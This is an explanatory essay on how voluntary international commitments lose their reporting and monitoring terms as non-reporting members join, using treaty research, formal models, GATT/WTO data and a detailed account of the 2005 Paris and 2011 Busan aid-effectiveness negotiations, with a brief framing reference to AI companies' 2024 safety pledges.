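# Why voluntary international commitments lose their reporting terms as non-reporting members join, and what this means for frontier AI safety pledges

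## What counts as the weakening of a reporting commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by states or companies that no court or treaty body can enforce. Governments have made such promises about development aid, for instance at Busan in 2011, and AI companies made some about the safety of their most advanced systems at the Seoul summit in 2024. Under many of these promises, each member reports its own actions to the other members, a secretariat or the public. Sometimes states or companies that do not disclose such things later join, and critics then complain that the reporting has weakened. They can mean several things by this, one of which is purely arithmetic and involves no change in any existing member's behaviour.

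### Why make a promise that nobody can enforce

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four practical reasons why states often prefer informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid the obstacles of ratification, to settle things quickly and quietly, and to keep room to modify or renounce the deal later. Informal agreements can still settle serious matters. Lipson's example is the Cuban missile crisis, which the two superpowers ended by informal agreement.

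The ratification problem is easiest to see in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and a nonbinding agreement needs no vote. In 2015 a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Obama administration had not submitted its nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and he answered in part that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and the Obama administration about five. They also surveyed officials and experts in more than a dozen other countries and found a similar drift towards nonbinding arrangements in many of them. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, lists the Copenhagen and Cancun climate accords, the Basel III framework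 for bank regulation, and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies among the results.

Companies cannot make treaties. Their alternative to a pledge is usually regulation, which takes longer to adopt and is harder to revise.

Negotiators give up some benefits when they choose a nonbinding agreement. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists what a binding one offers, including a directly enforceable commitment and the help of domestic courts. Guzman (2003) treats the treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as ways to make a promise more credible by making it more damaging to break. A government that is unsure whether it can keep its word therefore has a reason to leave out all three. But a promise without courts behind it depends more on information than a treaty does, because a court can order a party to produce documents. Without a court, as Bradley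 and colleagues note, agreements rely on coordination, reciprocity and reputation. A member that quietly breaks its promise suffers no harm to its reputation until somebody finds out.

Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, trace this reasoning to the political scientist Robert Keohane, who borrowed it from the economics of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one hold back, so some sales that would benefit both sides never happen. States likewise hold back from agreements when they cannot see one another's conduct. In a random sample of 235 treaties, Koremenos and Raustiala found that 134 set up a system for monitoring compliance. Eight of the nine disarmament treaties had one, but none of the eleven monetary treaties did. Their statistical test, which they label very preliminary, suggests that hidden conduct is the main reason treaties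 provide for monitoring. For an otherwise average treaty with no other incentive to cheat, the predicted chance of a monitoring clause rises from 44% to 92% when the parties cannot easily tell whether their partners are cooperating. Because the sample contains treaties and no pledges, it is evidence of where governments want information, but not of how often they get it when the promise is voluntary.

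### Reporting, monitoring, verification

Suppose ten households on a street promise one another to cut their water use by a fifth during a drought. Each household reports its use by reading its own meter every Sunday and pinning the number to a noticeboard. Monitoring is the collection and comparison of evidence on members' conduct by someone other than the member concerned. One neighbour does this by collecting the numbers, comparing them with last week's, noting whose lawn is still green, and comparing the total with the water company's figure for the ten houses. Verification is a check of whether a member's report is true, which she carries out when she reads the meter at number 7 herself and compares it with the number on the board.

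Arms-control specialists use "verification" to mean more than checking reports. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it as the whole process of gathering and analysing information to judge compliance, with monitoring as one part. Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides that process into five components: the treaty's language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. It describes evaluation as more political than technical. For example, if neighbours agree to limit their water use and one household exceeds the limit because of a leaking pipe, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a breach. The narrow sense of verification, checking reports, is more useful for judging a reporting clause because it distinguishes the case in which members keep sending reports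 but nobody checks them any longer.

Besides detecting violations, checks deter them and let members demonstrate compliance, according to UNIDIR. Deterrence works even when checks are patchy, because a would-be violator can never be certain of going unnoticed. Checks also give others a reason to believe an honest member's report, which that member can't provide alone.

Many treaties, however, do not name a checker. When treaties in the Koremenos and Raustiala sample require compliance data to be collected, the members usually supply it themselves. They do so in 91% of the economic treaties and 42% of the human rights treaties with such a requirement. Among the 53 treaties that rely on self-reporting, 75% of the economic ones and 33% of the security ones do not specify who verifies the data. So it is not unusual for a voluntary pledge to have no checker, and the lack of one is a sign of weakening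 only if the pledge used to have one.

Two more terms, depth and breadth, describe the promise as a whole. Depth is how far a commitment requires members to go beyond what they would do without it. If all ten households were going to let their lawns die anyway, the promised cut changes nothing, so its depth is close to zero even though the noticeboard will show a perfect record. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, describe a school of thought which holds that high compliance without strong enforcement probably means the agreement was shallow. Breadth is how many of the relevant states or companies belong, such as ten of the forty households on the street.

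A commitment can demand little of states' conduct and still impose real reporting duties, so how much it demands and how strong its reporting terms are need to be measured separately. Bernauer and colleagues contrast the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which states took on minor obligations that mostly concern reporting and review, with the Kyoto Protocol, which set numerical emission targets for a particular group of countries.

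### Seven questions for a reporting clause

Readers can ask seven questions about any reporting clause: who reports, on what, how often, to whom, whether the report is public, who checks it, and what happens if a member doesn't report. Two clauses from an imaginary pledge by drug companies to limit sales of antibiotics for farm animals show how much the answers can vary.

The strong clause reads, "Each member shall publish, by 31 March every year, the tonnes of antibiotics it sold for farm animals in the previous year, and shall send the figures to the secretariat. An outside auditor shall compare the figures with the member's sales records. On 1 May the secretariat shall publish the names of members that have sent nothing."

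The weak clause: "Members encourage one another to share relevant information on responsible sales, where appropriate, with interested partners."

| Question | Strong clause | Weak clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Each member | Whoever feels encouraged |
| On what? | Tonnes sold for farm animals | "Relevant information" |
| How often? | Yearly, by 31 March | No interval |
| To whom? | The secretariat | Unnamed "interested partners" |
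| Is it public? | Yes | No such duty |
| Who checks it? | An outside auditor with access to sales records | Nobody |
| What follows from silence? | Publication of the member's name | Nothing |
| Score | 7 | 0 |

A clause gets one point for each answer definite enough for an outsider to hold a member to it. To get the point on the fifth question, the clause must require members to publish. On the sixth it must name a checker, and on the seventh it must state a consequence.

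The sixth question has more than one good answer. Koremenos and Raustiala distinguish "police patrols", which are regular checks on members' conduct, from "fire alarms", which are reviews that start when an affected party complains. They expect patrols to work better where the facts are secret, and alarms to work better where victims can see the breach. Nobody outside the company sees the antibiotic sales ledger, so the invented pledge needs a patrol. On the seventh question, the consequence need not be a punishment. Woolf explains that even in nuclear arms control, a country that suspects a violation can begin by raising it with the other side, which can then explain itself or fix the problem.

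The score is crude, because losing the auditor probably does more damage than losing the date, yet either loss lowers the score by one point. It works best for comparing a clause with its own earlier wording. Without its deadline and list of names, the strong clause drops to 5, though someone skimming it would still read it as a firm duty. A revision could also change "each member" to "each founding member" and let the others report if they wish. The members would then have differentiated obligations, meaning that members of one agreement owe different things. The two groups would need separate scores, because the founders' clause would still score 7 and the newcomers' clause would not.

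### Three changes that look alike from a distance

Textual dilution is the removal or softening of reporting and monitoring terms in the agreed text. It may not change anyone's behaviour. Suppose nine of an agreement's ten members report, a rate of 90%, and the members then rewrite "shall report every year" as "may report". If the same nine keep reporting out of habit, the rate stays at 90% even though the text is weaker. Dilution can even raise the measured rate. If the new text requires only a one-line statement every three years, all ten members will probably comply.

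The other two changes happen while the text stays the same. Telling them apart requires separating incumbents, who belonged before membership expanded, from newcomers, who joined in the expansion. Reporting decay is a fall in actual reporting by incumbents. A composition effect is a fall in the average reporting rate that occurs only because newcomers report less than incumbents.

| | Incumbents reporting | Newcomers reporting | Reports in total | Overall rate |
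|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 9 of 10 | none yet | 9 | 90% |
| After widening, incumbents unchanged | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11 | 55% |
| After widening, with decay | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 | 40% |

In the middle row the rate has dropped by 35 points, although no incumbent has changed its behavior and outsiders receive eleven reports, up from nine. Someone who saw only the rate would call this a collapse. In the bottom row three incumbents have stopped reporting, and the total falls to eight reports, below the original nine. Of the 50 points lost since the start, 35 are due to composition and 15 to decay. The 15 points understate the decline among incumbents, whose own rate fell from 90% to 60%, because incumbents now make up only half of the membership.

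The overall rate can also understate a decline among incumbents. If all ten newcomers had reported while the number of incumbents reporting fell to six, the overall rate would be 80%, and the ten-point drop would conceal the same three departures. Calculating the incumbents' rate separately avoids both errors, but it requires a list of who reported in each year, not just a percentage.

Even clear evidence that reporting has decayed does not show why. The three incumbents may have stopped reporting because they saw newcomers stay silent without penalty, or they may equally have lost the official who used to fill in the form. A reporting rate also counts a forty-page account and a single sentence equally, so it does not capture a decline in the quality of reports.

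### Weak from the start, or about something else

Some agreements with poor reporting have not weakened, because their terms were weak from the start. Bernauer and colleagues quote an account by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom of the Mediterranean Plan, an environmental agreement whose negotiators reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping and providing no means of enforcing the minimal targets that remained. A low score today therefore does not prove decline without an earlier text to compare it with. That text may be a draft, since negotiators can soften terms before anyone signs to bring in a reluctant party, and the final version will not show the change.

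Other agreements change what they cover, and their reporting terms change as a result. The United States and Russia replaced the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with New START, which took effect in 2011. They agreed on different rules for sharing missile-test data and a different number and mix of on-site inspections, which the Obama administration described as simpler and cheaper. Woolf points out that a monitoring regime fits the limits it serves, so measures that were necessary under one treaty can be useless under the next. She attributes only part of the difference to this, and also cites a wish to cut cost and complexity, which can mean a real loss of information. Admiral Mullen, presenting the treaty for the American side, claimed that its verification was more effective than before. Whether or not the reporting terms weakened, new members were not the cause, because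 New START bound only the United States and Russia.

### What silence proves

A non-reporter is a state or company that does not give the information the agreement calls for, whatever it tells its own government. For example, one of the imaginary drug companies could file its sales, product by product, with a national medicines regulator that inspects its books, but send nothing to the secretariat. It would still be a non-reporter, because outsiders would not see the figures.

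Governments also keep lawful things quiet. For decades the American executive branch had no general duty to report its nonbinding agreements to Congress or to publish them, so its silence broke no rule. To study these agreements, Bradley and colleagues had to send freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies, and the two databases they built hold over three thousand agreements. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 now requires disclosure of some nonbinding agreements.

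UNIDIR observes that states differ widely in how open they habitually are, and that a few may avoid effective verification either because they do not intend to keep their word or because they fear the intrusion. Since outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, silence is poor evidence of misconduct, but it still deprives the other members of the information that a voluntary commitment depends on. An unchecked report can wrongly suggest compliance, and UNIDIR warns that even a formal verification system may, in rare cases, give a violator a false "clean bill of health".

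## Whether wider membership makes agreements weaker: the argument and its critics

If a voluntary commitment depends on information, it is odd that members ever admit a non-reporter on terms that let it stay silent. The usual explanation is that they had no choice. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. All members sign one common text.
2. Non-reporters refuse strong reporting terms.
3. Incumbents want the newcomers' signatures more than they want the terms.
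4. No other arrangement is available.

If all four are true, the incumbents will soften the reporting terms until the newcomers can accept them. Because the same text applies to every member, the incumbents' duties fall to the same level. This conclusion is about textual dilution, not reporting decay.

The text of an agreement shows whether all members accepted the same terms. They did not if the text or an annex gives some members reporting duties that others lack, as climate agreements have done.

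It is harder to tell whether non-reporters refuse strong terms. A government that publishes nothing about its arms sales might still sign a demanding clause, perhaps because somebody offers to pay for the paperwork, or because it does not intend to comply. If it does not intend to comply, its joining lowers the overall reporting rate without weakening the text, which is a composition effect rather than dilution. If non-reporters joined agreements with strong texts about as readily as those with weak ones, that would be evidence against this premise.

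Public statements reveal little about what incumbents want, since governments rarely announce that they gave up transparency to gain a signatory. Negotiating records are better evidence. They would refute the premise if they showed incumbents rejecting a candidate over reporting, or letting one leave rather than drop a clause. They would also refute it if they showed that incumbents wanted weaker terms themselves and used the newcomers as an excuse. It would be a strong hint of this if an incumbent proposed the softer wording before any newcomer had asked for it. The 2011 Busan aid negotiation is one place to look for such proposals.

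The claim that no other arrangement was available is wrong if negotiators passed over a workable alternative, such as a separate annex, a later deadline for newcomers, observer status, or money for states that joined on full terms. Members sometimes sign a single weak text even though a two-tier text was on offer. In those cases they chose to weaken the agreement, since they could have widened membership without doing so.

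Refuting a premise shows only that this argument does not explain what happened. The reporting terms may still have weakened, since negotiators also drop terms to save money or trouble when no new members are joining.

### The least enthusiastic party

The political scientist Arild Underdal gave an early version of this reasoning in 1980 and called it the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to the assumptions that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, that governments choose by weighing consequences, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. When such governments judge a proposal purely on its merits, they can agree only on "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

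Underdal allowed for exceptions to his law, since arguments, side payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant state. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. A powerful state is not always pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took effect although the United States had repudiated it. A non-reporting newcomer can therefore weaken the terms only if existing members think the agreement is worth little without the newcomer, which Underdal's law does not establish.

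Hovi and Sprinz list several limits to the law, one of which is that not every international body decides by unanimity. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that members follow in practice. Qualified majority voting accounts for 22% of the formal rules but only 8% of those followed in practice. Members evidently vote much less often than their formal rules allow, so this limit is smaller than those rules suggest.

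A more serious limit is that Underdal assumes each state goes its own way when talks fail. In an existing agreement, however, failure often leaves the old rules in force, so requiring unanimity makes strong rules as hard to weaken as new ones are to adopt. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the economic sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but once they were in place no single member could lift them.

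Suppose three newcomers join an agreement whose members already owe annual reports and can change the rules only by unanimity. The newcomers cannot weaken the reporting clause unless every existing member agrees. The argument that wider membership weakens agreements is therefore stronger for new texts than for amendments to old ones. Voluntary commitments fall between these cases, because governments can issue a vaguer declaration at the next summit without voting to repeal or amend last year's.

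Even when every member must agree, the least ambitious one sometimes loses. In the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious member when the European Community negotiated a directive on pollution from large power and industrial plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then gave way.

### What full compliance can hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responded to scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but doubted the conclusions drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching and attends thirty school concerts, half of them in a district that made no cuts. She counts about as few wrong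 notes in her own district as in the other and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Governments also choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that they promised little. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. The deeper the cut, the more either country gains by cheating, and the longer the other must threaten to retaliate. With the values used in the example, a 5% cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on those values, but they illustrate why deeper promises need harsher penalties.

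A member that fails to report under a voluntary commitment usually faces only embarrassment. Negotiators who expect this to have little effect have reason to require only what members would have published anyway, and everybody then complies. This can happen as easily among three like-minded founders as among thirty diverse members. A large agreement's weak reporting clause may therefore be due to weak penalties rather than the agreement's size.

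The managerial scholars gave reporting a larger role than this suggests. Two of them, Chayes and Chayes, argued that a high chance of discovery reduces the expected gain from a violation and so deters violations even without sanctions. If they are right, existing members who drop reporting terms to gain signatures are giving up one of the few things that lead members to keep an unenforced promise.

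Downs, Rocke and Barsoom returned to the question of membership in 1998 with a model that Gilligan simplifies in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Eleven states share a body of water and differ in how much each prefers to pollute it, with state 1 preferring the least. The members of an agreement vote on one pollution limit for all of them, and majority rule selects the limit that the middle member prefers. If all eleven join, the middle member is state 6, but if only the five cleanest join, it is state 3, which prefers a stricter limit.

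On this argument, an agreement should start with a few committed states and admit others as they become willing to accept the stricter limit. Applied to reporting, incumbents would admit a non-reporter only after it had started to report. Until the outsiders accept the terms, however, the club gets nothing from them. Gilligan also points out an odd feature of the model. States 1 and 2 prefer less pollution than the limit allows, so they could pollute more than before and still comply.

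### When members can owe different things

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between wide membership and strong terms comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. Under that requirement, admitting a reluctant state loosens the policy for all. Many agreements have no such requirement. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did not make each country emit the same amount, and the Kyoto Protocol's targets differed among the countries that had them.

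In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty, chooses whom to invite and names a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and the bargaining goes on. If a member later cheats, the others return to their old policies for a while. Each state loses utility as its own pollution moves away from the level it prefers, and also as the others pollute. Writing $x_i$ for what state $i$ emits and $z_i$ for what it would like to emit, its utility is

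$$U_i = -(x_i - z_i)^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2 .$$

Gilligan then works through a case with five states. States 1 to 4 would each like to emit 1 unit, and state 5 would like to emit 2. State 1 makes the proposal. He compares a treaty that includes state 5 with one that leaves it out.

| Emissions | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with state 5 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, the proposer | 0.465 | 0.514 |
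| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| All five states | 3.465 | 2.182 |

When state 5, the dirtiest, joins the agreement, states 2, 3 and 4 cut their pollution more. State 5's pollution harms them, so they gain when state 5 reduces it, and the proposer can ask them for steeper cuts without driving them away. Gilligan proves more generally that, in his model, adding a member never loosens any member's limit, except possibly the proposer's.

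The result depends on the rule that one refusal stops the treaty. State 5 would be better off outside, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any, with a utility of −0.549 against −0.739 inside. It signs only because its refusal would leave everybody polluting as before. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, which matters for voluntary commitments because the willing can usually go ahead without the unwilling. His model therefore gives little reason to think that a non-reporter will join, but a much better reason to think that the incumbents' duties need not fall if one does.

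Reporting looks like a good candidate for separate terms, because one government can publish audited figures every March while another sends a two-page letter. By contrast, members of a currency union cannot each choose their own money supply, and the European Community's common external tariff forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken, which led the United States to retaliate. Reported figures may need a common format to be added up, but not every member would have to fill in every box.

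Gilligan assumes, however, that every state wants the others to cooperate as much as possible, which may not hold for reporting. In his example of a shared body of water, the reluctant third state wants to go on polluting but does not want its neighbours to pollute, so it gains nothing from looser limits on them. A non-reporter may well want its neighbours to report less, because its silence is embarrassing when other members publish audited accounts, whereas it would not stand out if every member submitted a vague paragraph. A newcomer that thinks this way will ask for weaker terms for everybody and will refuse a two-tier text, partly because the lower tier carries a stigma. So it matters whether newcomers objected only to their own duties or also to the incumbents' duties. If they objected to both, the argument that wider membership weakens agreements applies again, even where separate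 terms are technically easy.

Members may also stick to a single text because of cost. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, compare a founder who offers all states one deal with a founder who tailors a deal to each. The single deal has to attract the state that finds compliance hardest, so every other state gets more than it needed to join. They call this excess the member surplus, by analogy with sellers who would have accepted less than the market price. A reporting clause written for the most secretive member also excuses the other members from duties they were ready to accept.

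Tailoring avoids the waste but takes more negotiation. If a hundred countries each negotiated with every other, they would need 4,950 separate talks. Thompson and Verdier therefore expect many regimes to combine a common text for most states, side deals for those with high costs, and exclusion for those with the highest. They also expect the common text to be shallow. On this account, an alternative nearly always exists, and it is more useful to ask how much negotiation it would have taken. Two side deals are not a great burden when two newcomers join thirty incumbents.

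### Five states and a reporting scale

A simple numerical example shows how much depends on the form of the agreement. Suppose five states are discussing how much each should report, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three incumbents will accept any level up to 8, while two newcomers will accept no more than 2.

If all five must sign one text and each has a veto, nobody can owe more than 2, and the total is 5 × 2 = 10. If the three incumbents go ahead alone, the total is 3 × 8 = 24. With differentiated obligations, the incumbents still owe 8 each and the two newcomers owe 2 each, so the total is 24 + 4 = 28.

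These totals count every state equally, which is misleading if the newcomers account for most of the risk. Suppose the agreement covers stocks of a dangerous material, and the two newcomers hold 90% of it. The last column below weights each group's score by its share of the stocks, which gives the average level of reporting on a tonne.

| Arrangement | Incumbents owe | Newcomers owe | Total score | Score per tonne |
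|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, all five sign | 2 each | 2 each | 10 | 2.0 |
| Incumbents alone | 8 each | nothing | 24 | 0.8 |
| Differentiated obligations | 8 each | 2 each | 28 | 2.6 |

The incumbents' club had more than twice the total of the common text, but it now comes last because its excellent reports cover only a tenth of the material. If the newcomers hold a share $r$ of the stocks, the club scores $8(1-r)$ per tonne and the common text scores 2, so the common text does better once $r$ passes three quarters. Incumbents may therefore be making a sensible trade when they accept weaker terms to bring in the main holders of a risk.

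That conclusion assumes that a score of 2 is worth a quarter of a score of 8. If the newcomers' weak clause yields one sentence every few years, it may be worth almost nothing, and the incumbents will have given up their own good reports for it. Differentiated obligations avoid this loss because the incumbents keep their 8 whatever the newcomers send. This arrangement does better in both columns, but only if the incumbents accept owing more than their rivals. If they refused to owe more than twice as much as the newcomers, they would owe 4 each, and the total would be 12 + 4 = 16, well below what the incumbents could achieve alone.

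A theoretical result is consistent with the last column. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave everybody better off than narrow, deep, long-lived ones. The benefit comes from a shared good such as a stable climate, not from information. Still, the result is a reason to consider what members got in return before calling weaker terms a failure.

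### What the data show

Most statistical tests of the trade-off use trade agreements, and most do not examine reporting. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a draft paper by Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), comes closest to following one agreement as it grows. It studies the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1948, and its successor from 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO). It measures depth by how much more two countries trade when both are members, after allowing for lasting features of the pair and for each country's circumstances in each year. Its main dataset has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012.

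They estimate that joint GATT membership raised trade by about a fifth when the agreement had ten members. By the time it had roughly 60 members, around 1964, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was largest at its start in 1995, when it had 98 members by their count, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at about 148 members, around 2005.

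The evidence of a trade-off is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. In the main analysis, the estimated decline in the GATT's effect is so uncertain that it is consistent with no decline, though it becomes steeper when the researchers analyse the GATT years separately. Under a stricter method, with more than a million observations, the trade-off still appears in the WTO but not in the GATT. With a different dataset and less strict controls, the GATT's effect falls substantially as membership grows but never disappears.

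Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of deciding by consensus. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it, and any member could hold up new rules. As governments lowered tariffs, they could protect their industries by other means that the members had failed to ban. Goldstein and Sykes also criticise the WTO's reliance on consensus and its requirement that members accept a negotiated package whole. They argue that these features and an activist appeals body eroded American support, and that the original GATT was more flexible. Their argument fits rather well with Gilligan's point that trouble comes from making a large and varied membership agree on one package, and not from its size alone.

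Even if the decline is real, it may be a composition effect. The estimates average over all member pairs in a given year, and later members may have gained less from joining than the founders did. And because the study measures trade flows, it does not show whether governments shared more or less information with one another as the organisation grew.

Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, compared 234 trade agreements. Larger groups wrote shallower agreements when making their first deal together, but this pattern was absent from follow-up agreements and from deals between a regional bloc and an outside party. They suggest that countries learn from a first agreement how to go further in the next, and that a bloc's institutions narrow the differences among its members before talks begin. If the same holds for reporting,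 a large mixed group drafting its first text runs the greatest risk of weak terms. But this study also measures the depth of trade commitments, and a follow-up agreement is not necessarily a wider one.

Bearce and colleagues note that the few earlier studies comparing agreements at a single point in time found little support for the trade-off. One used an expert survey to rate how deeply regional economic organisations cooperate, and found no relationship between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. But organisations with more members had more ambitious goals and covered more subjects. This may help explain why people believe in the trade-off, because an organisation looks weaker if it promises more and delivers the same.

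Only Bernauer and colleagues looked at monitoring itself, in a study of how the features of more than 200 global environmental treaties affected countries' decisions to join. Specific obligations, such as numerical targets, made countries less likely to join, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not. Financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes made them more likely to join. This is the most direct evidence against the premise that newcomers refuse strong reporting terms. It suggests that negotiators who want more signatures would do better to loosen a target, or pay for help in meeting it, than to drop monitoring.

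The finding is an average over all countries, however, so a handful of secretive states could be staying away from monitored treaties while others join more readily, without changing the average. It also groups monitoring with enforcement, and it counts provisions on paper whether or not anyone later sent a report. The orchestra problem applies here too: if negotiators include monitoring only where they know the important states will tolerate it, monitored treaties will attract plenty of members even though the same clause would have driven states away from other treaties.

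## How reporting terms are weakened in negotiation: the 2011 Busan aid agreement

Averages across two hundred treaties don't show who asked for a weaker clause, or when. The Busan agreement on development aid can be studied much more closely, because several drafts survive, along with a long account by one of the negotiators. China, India and Brazil joined the agreement at the last moment, and its monitoring terms were vaguer than those Western donors had accepted in 2005. These two facts do not by themselves show that the terms were weakened to bring the three countries in.

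### What donors promised in Paris

Ministers from rich and poor countries adopted the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness on 2 March 2005. The Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of Western donors within the OECD, was the main force behind it. The declaration concerned how donors give aid, not how much they give. Sohn's *Busan High-Level Forum* counts 56 commitments, some for donors and some for recipients. Donors' promises included paying on schedule, sending money through the recipient government's own accounts, and continuing to untie their aid. Recipients must spend tied aid on goods and services from the donor's own companies.

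The OECD (2005) text has 12 indicators, all but one with a numerical target for 2010. For example, donors had to halve the share of aid that they failed to pay out in the year they had scheduled it for. The exception was untying, whose target was only "continued progress over time". The signatories also agreed to hold two rounds of monitoring before they met again in 2008, and asked a working party hosted by the DAC to combine each country's figures into a periodic report.

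This monitoring was good enough to embarrass the donors and developing countries that had agreed to it. The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (2011), published ahead of the Busan meeting, found that they had made some progress but had fallen short of their goals for 2010. Sohn reports that they had fully met one indicator out of 12. Homi Kharas, writing for the Elcano Royal Institute, gives one out of 13, with moderate progress on another seven. The difference in totals probably comes from counting a two-part indicator twice.

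In *The Troubled Relationship of the Emerging Powers and the Effective Development Cooperation*, Bracho (2017), a Mexican diplomat who helped negotiate the Busan text, attributes the poor results partly to the fact that donors who kept the Paris promises lost some freedom to use aid for foreign policy or to benefit their exporters. In 2005 donors had not worked out how much this would hurt. By 2011 they knew, and they had to decide whether to set themselves new targets.

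### From Paris to Busan

Under the Paris Declaration a country was either a donor or a recipient. China, India and Brazil did not fit easily into either group, because they were giving more aid to poorer countries while still eligible for aid themselves. All three had some connection to the declaration. The OECD lists China among the countries that took part in Paris, although Sohn writes that China is not a signatory. Brazil's acceptance depended on a ratification that never came, according to Bracho, and India joined later but made clear that it was not joining as a donor. The DAC still had no promise from any of them about the aid they gave.

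The DAC tried several approaches. In 2007 it set up a working group for non-member donors, which put Poland and the Czech Republic together with India and China. The group disbanded after two meetings. At the next ministerial meeting, in Accra in 2008, the signatories encouraged developing countries that help one another (South-South cooperation) to use the Paris principles "as a reference". The donors' own targets for 2010 stayed in force. In April 2011 the DAC offered the emerging powers a dialogue without preconditions.

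That June, the working party's co-chairs circulated the OECD's *First Draft Outcome Document for the Fourth High-Level Forum on Aid Effectiveness* (2011). It contained a promise to develop a limited set of indicators and targets "and be monitored against them". In a box of options for discussion, the co-chairs also suggested separating the commitments everybody accepted from those a smaller group would take on.

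Eighteen negotiators, known as sherpas, were responsible for finishing the text. South Korea, the host, gave the three seats for middle-income countries to China, South Africa and Mexico, after Brazil declined one. When the sherpas first met, on 27 October, some traditional donors wanted the emerging powers to join the same system of commitments as everyone else. China replied that South-South cooperation was a voluntary supplement to Western aid. South Korea and Mexico proposed a compromise in which the emerging powers would accept lighter commitments.

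Mexico drafted a paragraph to that effect, borrowing the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" from the climate negotiations. The United States supported the phrase at first but then opposed it, because in the climate talks it had come to mean no responsibilities for developing countries. Japan objected to it on more basic grounds. China's own amendments got even less support, and China walked out, missing the last sherpa meeting in Paris. The traditional donors used its absence to rewrite Mexico's paragraph so that the emerging powers would join on the same basis as other providers.

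When the forum opened on 29 November, China, India and Brazil were saying they would not endorse the text as it stood. Brazil was the first to agree to sign, on the condition that the sherpas restored Mexico's paragraph. They did so after changing "differentiated responsibilities" to "differential commitments". Bracho says the change accommodated Western critics of the original phrase, whereas Sohn says it was meant to satisfy China.

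Brazil's decision left China and India more exposed. Enna Park, the South Korean negotiator, and Andrew Mitchell, the British development minister, then persuaded them to sign in return for a new second paragraph. According to Bracho, Mitchell was in Beijing by chance. De Renzio (2011), in *Principles without commitments?*, reports a rumour that he had flown there to negotiate.

The new paragraph in the final text states that what was agreed at Busan "shall be the reference for South-South partners on a voluntary basis" (United Nations, 2012, *Letter dated 9 March 2012 from the Permanent Representative of the Republic of Korea*). The rest of the agreement was also unenforceable, so critics called the newcomers' commitments "voluntary-voluntary". The organisers had already translated and printed the document when de Renzio reached the conference centre on the morning of 1 December, the last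 day, and all three countries endorsed it.

### Paris and Busan on the seven questions

The Busan text needs two scores because its second paragraph treats South-South partners separately from everyone else. The scores below are for each text's general monitoring terms on the day it was adopted.

| Question | Paris, 2005 | Busan, traditional donors | Busan, South-South partners |
|---|---|---|---|
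| Who reports? | Donors and recipients that agreed to the declaration | Donors | Whoever volunteers |
| On what? | 12 indicators | No indicators yet | Nothing specific |
| How often? | Two rounds before the 2008 meeting | "On a rolling basis" | No interval |
| To whom? | A working party hosted by the DAC | No channel yet | Nobody in particular |
| Is it public? | No such duty | Yes | No such duty |
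| Who checks it? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows from silence? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Score | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Paris nearly earns a fifth point on the question of who checks the figures. The signatories agreed to use existing peer reviews and to "explore" independent evaluation, but they gave nobody the task of checking. Paris also loses a point on publication because the declaration required only a periodic report, although the OECD did publish the results. Busan is firmer on publication because its signatories explicitly promised to publish the monitoring results.

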